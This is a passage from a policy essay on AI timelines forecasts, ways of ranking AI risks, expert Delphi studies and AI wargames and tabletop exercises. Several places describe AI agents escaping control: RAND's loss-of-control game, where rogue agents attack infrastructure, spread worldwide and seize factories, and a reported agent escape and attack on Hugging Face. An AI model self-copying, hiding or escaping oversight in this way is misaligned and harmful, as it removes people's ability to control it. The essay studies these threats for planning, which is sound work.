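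Past experience gives little reason to expect that debate will settle such questions. The Forecasting Research Institute designed its 2022 tournament to bring participants' views closer together. Superforecasters and experts went through four stages, with rewards for explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate, but their views on AI barely converged. At the end, the median expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%.

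Later results haven't shown which side to trust. When the Forecasting Research Institute scored the questions that had resolved, the most and least accurate groups were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, "nothing will change" and "the current trend will continue". Many of the questions were about rare events or slow-moving quantities, which favoured those rules. But neither rule can predict a break in a trend, such as an AI takeoff.

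Someone who rejected *AI 2027* as too fast and relied on mainstream opinion would have made a larger mistake by expecting progress to be too slow. Todd cites a December 2024 survey in which more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an unsolved problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems. AI appears to have solved one of those in September 2026. Todd had given a 7% chance of that happening by the end of 2027.

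### The model behind the dates

A forecast can look accurate for a while even if the reasoning behind it is bad. A computational physicist who writes as titotal went through the group's code in June 2025 in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*. The model's most important assumption was that AI's time horizon might grow "superexponentially", with each doubling taking 10% less time than the one before. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, the second 4.05 and the third about 3.6, so infinitely many doublings take a total of 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months.

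The curve therefore reaches an infinite time horizon in under four years, whatever the starting point. When one reader reran the simulation with models that could initially handle only 15-nanosecond tasks, the most likely arrival date for a superhuman coder was still 2026. Kokotajlo's group could answer that they used the curve only over a short period, and that growth in the time horizon might well speed up as longer tasks demand fewer new skills. But the physicist found almost no evidence for this particular curve, and showed that six different curves could arguably fit the same data, with forecasts for superhuman coding ranging from within a year to never.

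He also found that a graph the group had shared widely did not come from its model. The group conceded this, paid him $500 and withdrew one of its arguments, but maintained that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* welcomes his criticism but argues that he sometimes demands too close a match with past data. This complaint is fair, since no past data could show what happens once AI automates its own development. For the same reason, the forecasts depend mostly on the forecaster's judgement, and the simulations can make this judgement look firmer than it is.

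The group has since changed its methods and dates. It now also forecasts from coding uplift and revenue, and all three methods produce similar forecasts. The milestone it tracks is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. By August it was November 2027. Lifland's was January 2030, although both work from the same model.

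News coverage made these shifts harder to follow. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed* criticizes several newspapers for comparing the group's old single most likely year with its new median, the date by which it thinks the forecast event has a 50% chance of having happened. When a forecast has a long tail of late dates, the median falls after the most likely year, so the comparison overstated how much later the group's forecast had become. The group accepts some blame for not displaying its old medians prominently.

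### When the date matters

The lead-time rule needs a date. Suppose officials want a three-year verification programme to finish before the Automated Coder arrives. They should begin in late 2026 according to Kokotajlo's median from the start of 2026, but should have begun in late 2024 according to his August median. Lifland's median gives them until January 2027. No budget office can follow a number that moves this much, so officials would do better to ask how early the milestone could plausibly come and what it would cost to be ready by then. Kokotajlo and Lifland are closer on how early it could come, putting a 10% chance on the Automated Coder arriving by January 2027 and June 2027 respectively.

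The physicist advises making plans that hold up under extreme uncertainty. *The practical value of flawed models* replies that such plans may not exist in AI governance. Someone who expects human-level AI within a few years should seek influence with the current administration, while someone who expects it in thirty should spend years building expertise, and a compromise may be bad in both cases. Doing nothing is also a bet on one date. This argument is convincing for a person choosing a career but less so for a ministry, which can hire people for both approaches and prepare a strong measure without putting it into effect.

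Other uses of a scenario hardly depend on the date. Officials rehearsing a response to an AI agent that has broken into a hospital's network need to know how such an agent gets in, copies itself and hides. The rehearsal is still useful if the break-in comes in 2029 instead of 2027. The date also matters little when testing whether a liability law would restrain a company racing its competitors. But for these uses the scenario must get the mechanism right, because a team that practises switching off one data centre will be badly prepared for an agent that runs on thousands of rented machines.

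Ranking AI risks against each other falls somewhere in between. A planner can tolerate an error of two years, but not one of thirty.

### What the end of 2027 could settle

Whether the Automated Coder arrives by the end of 2027 is an obvious test, but a pass would be stronger evidence than a fail. Kokotajlo gives it slightly more than a 50% chance. Suppose a sceptic gives it 5%. Its arrival would be strong evidence for Kokotajlo's view, which made that outcome about ten times as likely as the sceptic's did. If it doesn't arrive, that would be fairly weak evidence against him, because the sceptic's view made that outcome only about twice as likely as his did.

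Some of the sceptics' own tests are weak for the same reason. *My AI Predictions for 2027* predicts that by the end of 2027 AI will not outperform most programmers or AI researchers, greatly speed up software projects, or have taken many jobs outside a few fields. One of the scenario's writers replied that he agreed with most of the list as a median forecast, and gave roughly a one-in-five chance to progress as fast as the scenario's or faster. Both also expected no important scientific breakthroughs from AI by the end of 2027, except by accident. According to Todd, AI had solved hundreds of significant open problems in mathematics by October 2026.

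Coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers, would distinguish the views better if someone could measure it well. Kokotajlo assumes that AI had doubled programmers' speed by August 2026 and that the gain above normal speed doubles every five months. Programmers would then work about ten times as fast as normal by the end of 2027, compared with about 3.5 times if the gain doubled only once a year. Surveys of enthusiastic employees can't reliably distinguish these outcomes, so METR or a similar organization would need to run experiments that randomly assign who may use AI, and enthusiasts would have to agree to take part.

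Even if AI makes coding ten times faster, it might not be able to run a research programme. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, points out that coding is a shrinking part of what staff at AI companies do, and that the tasks in METR's tests are unusually clear. When a model completes a group of tasks half the time on average, it fails every attempt at roughly a third of them. He looks instead at experiments in which AI manages a real shop or café, with suppliers, staff and paperwork. If coding has sped up tenfold by late 2027 and AI managers still can't keep a café supplied, messy work is probably a barrier to automated research.

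Planners also need to test the scenarios' political forecasts. In the scenario from Kokotajlo's group, China merges its AI projects in 2026, and Aschenbrenner expected a formal US government project by 2027 or 2028. If coding uplift is near tenfold by then and neither has happened, planners will need scenarios in which AI advances rapidly while several private companies in each country still control it.

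## How should risks be ranked when the stories disagree?

A ministry writing next year's budget has to rank the risks now, without waiting until the end of 2027 to find out whose story was right. Planners use several reasonable rules for ranking, and two people who agree on every number can still rank the risks in opposite orders if they use different rules.

### Two invented risks

Suppose risk A has a 90% chance each year of causing 1 unit of harm, and risk B has a 1% chance of causing 200 units. A might be a common kind of fraud, and B a rare but enormous cyberattack.

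The most familiar rule is to rank risks by expected harm, the probability of an event multiplied by its size. A's expected harm is 0.9 units a year and B's is 2.0, so B comes first. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) notes that the risk-management standard ISO 31000 recommends this rule and advises organisations to divide their effort in proportion to expected harm.

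Another rule is to rank risks by how much harm a given budget would prevent. Suppose the ministry's money would prevent 30% of the harm from A but only 5% of the harm from B, because nobody has found a good defence against B. The ministry would prevent 0.27 units of harm by working on A and 0.10 by working on B, so A comes first. B would rank first only if the same money could prevent more than 13.5% of its harm.

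A planner can also compare urgency with consequence. A already happens nearly every year, while B would do far more damage if it came.

| Rule | Risk A | Risk B | Comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected harm per year | 0.9 | 2.0 | B |
| Harm averted by the budget | 0.27 | 0.10 | A |
| Urgency | Nearly every year | About once a century | A |
| Consequence of one event | 1 | 200 | B |

Ranking by harm averted is the best of these rules for spending a fixed budget, because it measures what the spending achieves. Dividing the budget in proportion to expected harm would send 69% to B. If the harm averted is proportional to spending, that split would avert about 0.15 units, little more than half of what the ministry would avert by spending everything on A. The first million usually does more good than the tenth, so dividing the budget is often sensible, but the shares needn't be proportional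 to expected harm.

Planners seldom know figures like the 30% and the 5%, but expected harm is still a good guide to where to look for better remedies. If research made it possible to avert another 15% of either risk's expected harm, it would prevent 0.30 units a year for B and only 0.135 for A.

Ministers also have a political reason to prefer A. B has about a 90% chance of not happening within ten years, and if it doesn't, a minister who prepared for it has nothing to show voters.

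### What 272 experts put first

To rank real AI risks, Saeri and colleagues ran a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and may then change their own. They recruited 272 experts from 37 countries for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 completed all three. The study covered 24 risks, and each expert rated only those they knew about. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5).

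These five risks had the highest average severity if governments and companies add no new safeguards:

| Risk | Average severity | Chance of catastrophe, 2025–2030 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities, such as deception or self-copying | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% |
| Competitive dynamics, or racing between developers | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% |
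| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% |

The averages are so close that the order within the five means very little. The categories also overlap, since an AI that helps someone make a bioweapon belongs under both dangerous capabilities and weapons.

The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe by 2030. These chances shouldn't be added together, because one event could count under several headings, and Saeri and colleagues didn't ask how likely at least one catastrophe was.

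Two risks with the same average severity can have very different expected harm. On the study's scale, a risk that is certain to kill 50 people scores 3. A risk with an even chance of killing nobody or more than a million people also scores 3, because the average of 1 and 5 is 3. The expected deaths are 50 for the first risk and more than 500,000 for the second. A planner who wants to apply the ISO rule would do better to start from the chance of catastrophe, though even that doesn't distinguish a million deaths from a billion.

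The order changed when the experts named the three risks that worried them most. Of the panel, 26.8% chose weapons and cyberattacks, 23.5% chose power centralisation and 22.1% chose disinformation and influence. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth on this question but twentieth by severity. For this question, experts could choose any risk on the list, including those outside their own field, so some of the difference may come from how much attention a risk gets.

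The experts also repeated their estimates on the assumption that governments and companies take "pragmatic", cost-effective measures. The estimated chance of catastrophe fell from about 17% to 7% for competitive dynamics and from 18% to 11% for power centralisation. Power centralisation therefore ranks slightly higher by the chance of catastrophe without the measures, but competitive dynamics ranks higher by how much the measures reduce that chance.

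This is a crude substitute for harm averted. Saeri and colleagues described the measures briefly, so each expert may have imagined a different package, and nobody estimated what any package would cost. A risk that starts high can also fall further.

### What counts as a catastrophe, and by when

The 18-out-of-24 result depends heavily on the definition of catastrophe. The experts could count a risk as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion, or did comparable intangible damage, such as a worldwide "authoritarian lock-in". If the first two thresholds are equally bad, one death is as bad as losing $100,000, which is far below the value that regulators in rich countries usually put on preventing a death. Saeri and colleagues suspect that authoritarian lock-in is closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. Two risks can therefore have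 the same 15% chance of catastrophe even though one catastrophe would be far worse than the other.

The financial threshold is probably the easiest of these to reach. The researchers first set it at $10 billion, then raised it to $100 billion after a trial with six experts because some risks already do more than $10 billion of damage every year. At least one panellist still reached the new threshold by adding up ordinary losses. This expert put the cost of scams in Australia alone at around $10 billion a year and treated $20 billion a year worldwide as catastrophic, presumably because that makes $100 billion over five years. Counted this way, fraud could reach the same severity level as a million deaths without any single disaster. If the $100 billion had to come from one event, fraud would rarely qualify.

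Another panellist asked what the harm should be compared with. Doctors use a formula to estimate kidney function, and some versions overestimate it for certain groups, who then wait longer for transplants and are more likely to die waiting. But if the alternative was an expensive blood test that their insurance wouldn't cover, some of them might have died anyway. An expert who counts all of these deaths will rate the risk higher than one who counts only those the alternative would have prevented.

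Estimates are much lower under a stricter definition. Earlier forecasting tournaments, including one that set the bar at 800 million deaths, produced estimates of 0.01–0.35% by 2030. The superforecasters who took part probably account for some of the gap, but the higher bar must explain much of it. A minister who takes "18 of 24" to mean a million deaths from each risk has misunderstood the result. The 10% threshold is also arbitrary. The interval for false information spans it, and Saeri and colleagues accept that small changes to the definitions could move a risk across.

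The time horizon can matter even more. The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026) ranks "adverse outcomes of AI" 30th among global risks over the next two years and 5th over the next ten. This jump may be exaggerated because the report ranks misinformation (2nd over two years) and cyber insecurity (6th) separately. AI contributes to both, so some of its near-term harm is probably counted under those risks.

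### Who is on the panel

Responses to a smaller European study had a different emphasis. In *Governing rapid technological change*, Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025) questioned 29 policymakers, academics and others in two rounds in mid-2024. They used a "policy Delphi", which aims to bring out disagreements rather than reach a consensus. Several respondents wrote that near- and mid-term risks to society concerned them more than long-term existential ones.

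In the first round, 22 people chose up to three leading risks to democratic societies. Twelve chose the concentration of power in AI companies, ten chose disinformation and nine chose discrimination, while only five chose the safety of advanced AI. In a group this small, each person accounts for 4.5 percentage points. The question's focus on democracy must also have affected the answers, since it naturally brings power and disinformation to mind.

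When the same panel ranked priorities for AI policy, it put evaluating the safety of advanced models second, behind transparency and fairness. The study is therefore only weak evidence that European experts don't care about advanced AI. Many panellists also found ranking difficult because they thought several options were equally important, and Ojanen and colleagues dropped ranking questions from the second round.

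The choice of panelists probably affected at least one ranking. Only two of the 22 panelists came from industry, and the panel ranked the worry that regulation might stifle innovation last of seven emerging issues. Ojanen and colleagues suspect the panel's make-up explains this, and a panel of start-up founders would surely have ranked it higher.

Saeri and colleagues have a similar problem on a larger scale. They recruited experts partly through referrals and an open call, and people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues. Letting experts rate only their own fields draws on their knowledge but may also draw on heightened concern. Of the 211 experts who gave a region, 79% were in North America or Europe and two were in Africa. Reweighting the answers by population wouldn't fix this, because nearly a fifth of the world's people live in Africa and each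 of those two experts would have to count for almost a tenth of the panel.

Concentrated power and disinformation rank high in both studies, even though their questions and dates differed. This agreement is reassuring, but the members of both panels came mostly from Western universities and research organisations.

African governments start from a different problem, which is development. Iluobe and Selvan read official documents instead of polling experts, so their results aren't directly comparable with either Delphi study. All 13 national AI strategies they examined heavily emphasized development. They rated attention to safety as high in two, Nigeria's and Morocco's, and low in six. These ratings can differ between documents from the same country. Ethiopia's strategy scored fairly well on safety, but its public statements scored low.

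One explanation is that a government short of clinics and electricity treats AI safety as a luxury. Iluobe and Selvan think this is only partly right, because some of the harms have already occurred. During Kenya's 2022 elections, for example, doctored audio clips helped inflame ethnic tensions. They also argue that governments' optimism and lobbying by large technology companies make the choice between safety and development look starker than it is.

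Those are good reasons for African governments to pay more attention to safety, but they don't make the original priority irrational. Saeri and colleagues asked only about harm from AI, so their panel couldn't rank the harm of going without it. In a country with very few doctors, a two-year delay to a diagnostic tool might cause more deaths than several of the 24 risks. A local panel might also add risks, such as the "data colonialism" discussed in Kenya's strategy, which isn't a separate category among the 24.

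### Sorting by urgency and consequence

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), which researchers in Beijing wrote with contributors from companies such as Huawei and Tencent, sorts risks into a grid by urgency and consequence instead of ranking them in a single list. Each box in the grid has a different kind of response. Urgency depends on how often the harm already happens, how fast it spreads and how long people have to intervene. Consequence depends on how far the harm reaches, how long it lasts and whether it is reversible.

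| | Local or easy to correct | Widespread or hard to reverse |
|---|---|---|
| **More urgent** | Respond quickly and contain the harm | Test before deployment and keep ways to intervene |
| **Less urgent** | Manage routinely and review from time to time | Monitor for years and adjust early |

Voice-cloning fraud belongs in the top left because criminals can repeat it quickly, but each case hurts one family. Banks, phone companies and platforms should respond by sharing reports, warning likely victims and helping people get their money back.

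Job losses among young people fit better in the bottom right. The World Internet Conference cites Bank of Korea research that found employment among South Koreans aged 15 to 29 fell by 285,000 between June 2022 and June 2026. Industries highly exposed to AI accounted for 268,000 of that decline, while their employment of people in their fifties rose. The bank couldn't separate AI's effect from other changes in hiring. Officials should therefore track jobs by age and occupation, and adjust training as the evidence improves, before they commit to an expensive remedy.

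Loss of control is harder to place. Everyone would put it on the right-hand side of the grid, but Kokotajlo would call it urgent, while Narayanan, who doubts that an intelligence explosion is close, might be content to monitor it. The World Internet Conference leans towards Kokotajlo, since it wants developers to be cautious with work that could lead to superintelligence until they can show adequate safety and control. The grid narrows this disagreement to how much time people will have to intervene, but doesn't resolve it.

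This helps the ministry more than a single ranking would. The complaints team and the emergency team would do different work, and officials can plan for both without deciding which danger is worse. But they still have to divide the money, and the grid has no costs or numerical thresholds to help them. It also leaves out military uses, including autonomous weapons, which fall within a category that the Delphi panel put near the top.

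Officials would also need to redo the exercise regularly. Before July 2026, they might reasonably have treated AI agents escaping from a test as a risk to monitor in the laboratory, but that position would be hard to defend after the attack on Hugging Face.

### Which disagreements evidence could settle

Better evidence would help with some of these disputes much more than others. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) tried to identify which, using interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast between 2018 and March 2026. They had AI models break each guest's argument into premises and label each premise as a current fact, a forecast, a belief about cause and effect, a definition or a value. The models then paired optimists with pessimists and looked for "root" disagreements, meaning those that don't follow from another disagreement.

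| Debate | Cause and effect | Forecasts | Current facts | Values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risk | 40% | 26% | 19% | 11% |
| Jobs | 38% | 48% | 8% | 7% |
| AI companionship | 42% | 11% | 7% | About a third |

(The values figure for companionship covers all disagreements, not just root ones.)

The AI researcher Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy both treat human extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up and whether people could recover from a failure. OpenAI's Sam Altman and the investor Ray Dalio agree that AI will eliminate many jobs. They disagree about whether the gains will spread, a question for economists, and whether people who lose out need urgent help even if the change is good on average, a question of values.

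More data would help least in the debate over AI companionship. Eugenia Kuyda, who founded the companion app Replika, argues that talking to an AI can reduce loneliness. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman doesn't dispute the measured results, but he doubts that comfort from an artificial partner is what people should want.

Standards of proof also seem to matter, though Koçak and colleagues have no category for them. Yampolskiy compares controlling superintelligence to keeping the most complex software ever written free of bugs for a century, and he wants a guarantee. LeCun expects people to develop countermeasures as problems appear, much as they developed spam filters. Even if the two agreed on the chance of failure, LeCun might accept a risk that Yampolskiy would refuse. More testing could lower the estimated risk, but it couldn't determine how much risk is acceptable.

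The podcast leans towards science and technology, so it may include few of the critics who object to AI on grounds of justice, and their disagreements with the industry could be about values much more often. The companionship sample was also small, so the larger role of values there might be due to chance. Still, most of the recorded disagreement about extinction and jobs is about how the world works or what will happen next, and research can narrow that disagreement.

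### What ministers still have to choose

Some risks rank high under nearly every rule. Weapons and cyberattacks were among the Delphi panel's top risks for both severity and the chance of catastrophe, and ranked first among its concerns. The experts also expected pragmatic measures to cut the chance of catastrophe by nine percentage points. A ministry can start work on weapons and cyberattacks before it ranks the other risks, as long as it checks what the measures cost.

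Elsewhere the ranking depends on choices that experts have no special authority to make, such as how many dollars or how much lost privacy is as bad as a death, and whose harm counts. Saeri and colleagues defined ten kinds of harm, none of which directly covered harm to animals or AI systems. They left AI welfare out of their main comparisons because experts struggled to fit it into those categories.

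Fairness can also change the ranking. The panel judged AI users and bystanders to be the most vulnerable to nearly every risk, and developers and governments to be the most responsible for reducing the risks. Suppose risk A falls mainly on elderly people who can't easily protect themselves. If ministers weight their losses more than about 2.2 times as heavily as other people's, A overtakes B on expected harm too. Ministers should publish the weight so that voters can object to it.

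## Do stories and exercises change what decision-makers do?

A ministry can rank its risks, choose a good scenario, run an exercise on it and then carry on as before. An exercise or a story can change people's minds, change institutions' plans and make those plans work better, but these are separate effects. An official might come out of an exercise newly worried about rogue AI and never raise it when budgets are set. A ministry might write an emergency plan that fails in a real emergency. Most of the evidence on AI exercises concerns what participants thought.

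### RAND's "Day After" games

RAND's method is older than the current interest in AI. RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare* describes six runs of a game called "The Day After . . .", in which senior national-security staff and people from the telecoms industry handled an information-warfare crisis during an imagined US-Iran conflict. RAND had already used the method to study nuclear proliferation.

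The AI version takes two hours and needs no preparation, as Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues explain in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (2025). Ten to 16 players usually play the president's senior security advisers, with a facilitator as National Security Advisor. An expert briefs them on a crisis 12 to 18 months in the future. They discuss options that their imaginary staff have drawn up, and recommend one. In the second turn, they receive new information, usually bad, and reconsider their recommendation.

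RAND's Rich Girven counted 52 games across nine scenarios in about a year, with more than 1,400 player hours, which works out at about 13 people per game. RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* now puts the number of games in the hundreds. Adding the totals from separate reports would probably count some games twice, because two RAND reports cover overlapping dates and both include a scenario called Business and Civil Society. One covers 26 games from June 2025 to February 2026, and the other, *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios*, covers 26 from April 2025 to May 2026.

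RAND ran its loss-of-control game four times, starting in spring 2025. In the first turn, a cyberattack hits driverless cars, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States. It kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, the players learn that AI agents acting on their own carried out the attack. The agents have spread around the world, are taking over factories, and don't communicate.

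The players' advice depended on whom they blamed. If China had attacked, they considered it an act of war and wanted to pre-empt further Chinese moves, for example around Taiwan. If rogue agents had attacked, they wanted China's help to lock down networks at once. A government can't easily do both, so players also looked for steps that made sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised. They identified these low-regret measures without calculating regret.

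Current or former officials filled only 17 of the 50 places in the four games, and 11 of those 17 were in a single game. In another game, nine of the 12 players were junior analysts. The results therefore mostly show what analysts think officials would need.

Some exercises involve people closer to power. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on three games in which senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France played cabinet members. *Red Kraken*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a game with members of two House committees. A bipartisan group played the American side against an AI agent trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations.

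### What players kept asking for

In the seven games covered by RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games*, players struggled to separate genuine protest from foreign influence in time to respond. In the games, China exploits American anger about lost jobs and unsafe AI, then escalates to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. The players, who were former federal officials, law students, academics and RAND researchers, also noticed that state and local officials might face the crisis first, without clear channels for communicating with the federal government.

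In the European officials' game, criminals exploit FlowGPT, a fictional model that the government has publicly backed. The officials debated whether the attacks amounted to a national emergency when they could have been responding, and came away wanting thresholds agreed in advance. They also depended on the developer's own account of how dangerous its model was, and acting against the developer meant admitting that the government had backed the wrong company. In the second turn, a rival releases an equally capable model that anyone can download, and the government loses even the leverage it had over FlowGPT.

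Players in RAND's economic games, who came from government, business and civil society, also wanted triggers. In nearly every game, they warned that AI could displace workers faster than retraining schemes or unemployment systems could respond. Income tax revenue would shrink just as more people needed help. RAND's recommendations include emergency spending powers that legislators approve in advance and that take effect when job losses pass a set level.

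Players most often ask for playbooks, which are written plans for who does what in a given crisis. Players in the loss-of-control games wanted them for shutting down vulnerable infrastructure, talking to the public and reaching other governments. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports similar requests from ten games with 119 participants, in which an AI-designed virus escapes and causes a pandemic. Those players ranked better disease surveillance as their most urgent need.

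This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. RAND designed the games to answer three questions, including which playbooks players thought somebody should write, so its notetakers were looking for them. They also recorded needs that a discussion only implied, so a group could count as asking for a playbook even if nobody used the word. For the economic games, RAND staff used an internal AI tool to combine the notes and checked the result.

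Games by other designers have had similar results. In *A Playbook for Winning the Cyber War*, Harding, Dickson and Pusztaszeri put American policymakers through simulated destructive cyberattacks and found that they had no coherent framework for thinking about cyber conflict. But a player's wish for a playbook shows only that she felt unprepared. Smith and colleagues suggest giving future players a draft playbook to criticise, or the ability to identify the attacker quickly. If RAND gave these to some groups and not others, it could start to learn which ones help.

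### Players who wanted to escalate

*Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise* describes the six games that produced the most worrying behaviour, which were played in 2025 and called Cyber Surprise. In the scenario, American intelligence discovers that China has an AI system, LING MAO, that quickly finds and repairs software flaws. The United States has long used such flaws to spy on Chinese networks and is now losing access. Over the following week, cyberattacks hit American banks, factories and phone companies, and Taiwan's networks fail as a typhoon approaches. The evidence points to China but doesn't prove that its government ordered the attacks.

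Many players wanted to sabotage LING MAO or use the remaining access before it vanished, a choice several described as "use it or lose it". Some raised the possibility of stealing the model. Yet players complained that they knew very little about what LING MAO could do or how advanced comparable American models were.

The story pushes players in this direction. American access is already shrinking, so waiting has an obvious downside, and no player suffers if China retaliates. RAND could test how much the shrinking access matters by running the same game with other groups and leaving the access intact. The published games have no such control group. They show that experienced people can talk themselves into escalation on poor evidence, which is a useful warning, but they can't show how often a real cabinet would.

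### Did playing change anyone's mind?

A game can reveal what players already believe without changing it. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarises six games in which China launches a $200 billion programme to build AGI within a year, and an American company then says it has built it first and asks for government support. Players who mainly feared falling behind China wanted to speed up American AI or hold China back. Those more worried about safety would have given up some of America's advantage for an understanding with China. The players heard the same briefings but drew opposite conclusions, apparently because they already held different views of AGI. RAND's facilitators ask players at the end to look back on their first response, but the reports don't compare players' beliefs before and after the game.

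Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game by Shahar Avin and colleagues, gives players more freedom than a RAND game, which begins after the crisis has happened. Players run governments and AI companies over several simulated years, choose which technologies to develop, decide whether to race or make deals, and can cause the crisis themselves. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), by Ross Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, draws lessons from 43 games over four years. Races tended to destabilise the world, players often reached international agreements but struggled to make them last, and cybersecurity strongly affected who came out ahead.

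The fragile agreements are relevant to Plan A, since they arose among players who were free to cooperate. But the lessons come from the facilitators' experience of running the games, and the designers decided in advance how technologies develop and which ones are dangerous. Players will find that racing is risky if the rules make it so. The game is probably better for teaching people how it feels to be in an arms race than for predicting how one would go.

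### A film that reached the president

The best-known case of a story changing government policy is the Hollywood film *WarGames*, in which a teenager breaks into a military computer and nearly starts a nuclear war. The journalist Fred Kaplan recounts in *Dark Territory* (2016) that President Ronald Reagan watched it at Camp David on 4 June 1983, the day after its release. A few days later, Reagan described the plot at a White House meeting and asked General John Vessey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether this could really happen. Vessey reported back a week later that the problem was much worse than the president thought. In September 1984, Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 145, on the security of government telecommunications and computers.

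The public directive shows that the government changed its plans, but the evidence that the film contributed comes mainly from Kaplan's account. Experts had known about the weakness for years. Willis Ware, a computer scientist at RAND, had warned about it in 1967, and the film's writers consulted him. *WarGames* probably drew attention to the weakness rather than providing new information, and it led to action because a president asked a specific question of someone who could find the answer.

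It is less clear whether the policy that the story started was any good. The directive gave the National Security Agency a large role in protecting civilian computers as well as military ones, and many members of Congress objected to giving a spy agency that role. A little over three years later, Congress partly undid the policy with the Computer Security Act of 1987, which gave responsibility for most civilian systems to the National Bureau of Standards.

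Reagan's diary gives firmer evidence about another film, though only about its effect on him. In October 1983 he watched *The Day After*, a television drama about nuclear war in Kansas, and wrote that it left him "greatly depressed". He concluded that the country had to do all it could to have a deterrent and to prevent nuclear war, a conclusion that could support both more missiles and arms control.

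### Readers of AI scenarios

In May 2025, Vice President JD Vance told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat that he had read *AI 2027*. When Douthat asked whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause as well. This resembles the argument for continuing development in the scenario's "race" ending. The interview shows that Vance took the question seriously, but not that the scenario changed any decision.

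Investors can react to a story faster than governments can. In February 2026, Citrini Research, an investment-research firm, published *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, a fictional memo dated June 2028, in which AI has put many office workers out of a job and the stock market has crashed. On the next trading day, shares fell in several companies it named, including DoorDash and American Express. Many commentators blamed the memo. It probably contributed, since the companies had little else in common, but investors were also digesting news about American tariffs and Anthropic's latest tools, and nobody can say how much each mattered. Investors could also have sold without believing the story, if they expected other people to sell because of it.

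Falling share prices may get politicians' attention, but they aren't a change in policy. A finance ministry adopting something like RAND's emergency spending trigger, and citing the memo in its reasons, would be stronger evidence that the memo influenced policy.

### Scenarios inside departments and companies

Britain's scenarios have had more time to influence policy. The Government Office for Science says departments have used the 2023 set "widely across government" and it is in regular demand. The Department of Health and Social Care adapted them for its own work. This is evidence that officials find the scenarios useful, although the office is reporting on its own product. It is much harder to identify a policy that a department changed because of them.

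The 2026 version could make such changes easier to trace. Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026) reports that departments are supposed to ask how they would know which future was arriving and what they would have to measure. If a department published those measures with its original plan, outsiders could later see whether it had changed the plan and why. The chief scientific adviser, Angela McLean, hopes the scenarios will become a shared baseline across government. That would make departments' plans more consistent, but it would also give them all the same blind spots.

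Curi (2026), in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, reported for Axios in October that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies were also privately working through what would happen after an AI catastrophe. They think the most likely catastrophe is a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, or even power and water. Many industry insiders expected a major event within six to 12 months. OpenAI told Curi that its teams discuss a range of scenarios and don't treat them as inevitable, while Anthropic declined to comment.

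These rehearsals seem to affect what the companies do, but much of the effect is on lobbying. The planners assumed that Democrats would gain power in the midterm elections and try to shut AI down after a disaster. According to Curi, their work is mainly educating members of Congress. Executives don't expect regulation to pass now, but they want to influence the laws that politicians turn to after a disaster.

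Legislators could benefit from such briefings, since a Congress that understands AI is less likely to pass a useless law in a panic. But the companies would be teaching legislators how to respond to a disaster that the companies themselves might have caused. A committee could protect itself by drafting its own emergency bill first, with advice from people who don't work for the companies. Since a plan for hearings wouldn't help a hospital that had lost power, the committee could also reasonably ask the companies what their rehearsals had changed about their security.

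### What controlled studies found

Management researchers have tested scenario planning more rigorously than anyone has tested AI exercises. In experiments with business students, Paul Schoemaker (1993) found that working with scenarios could widen the ranges people gave for uncertain quantities. That is usually an improvement, because most people's ranges are too narrow, but a range can become too wide to help with planning.

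In *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning*, Philip Meissner and Torsten Wulf (2013) compared graduate management students who used scenario planning with others who used conventional strategy tools. The scenario planners did better on the study's measure of decision quality. They were also less prone to the framing effect, the tendency to choose differently depending on whether the same outcome is described as a gain or a loss. However, this was an exercise, and the students didn't have to live with the results of their decisions.

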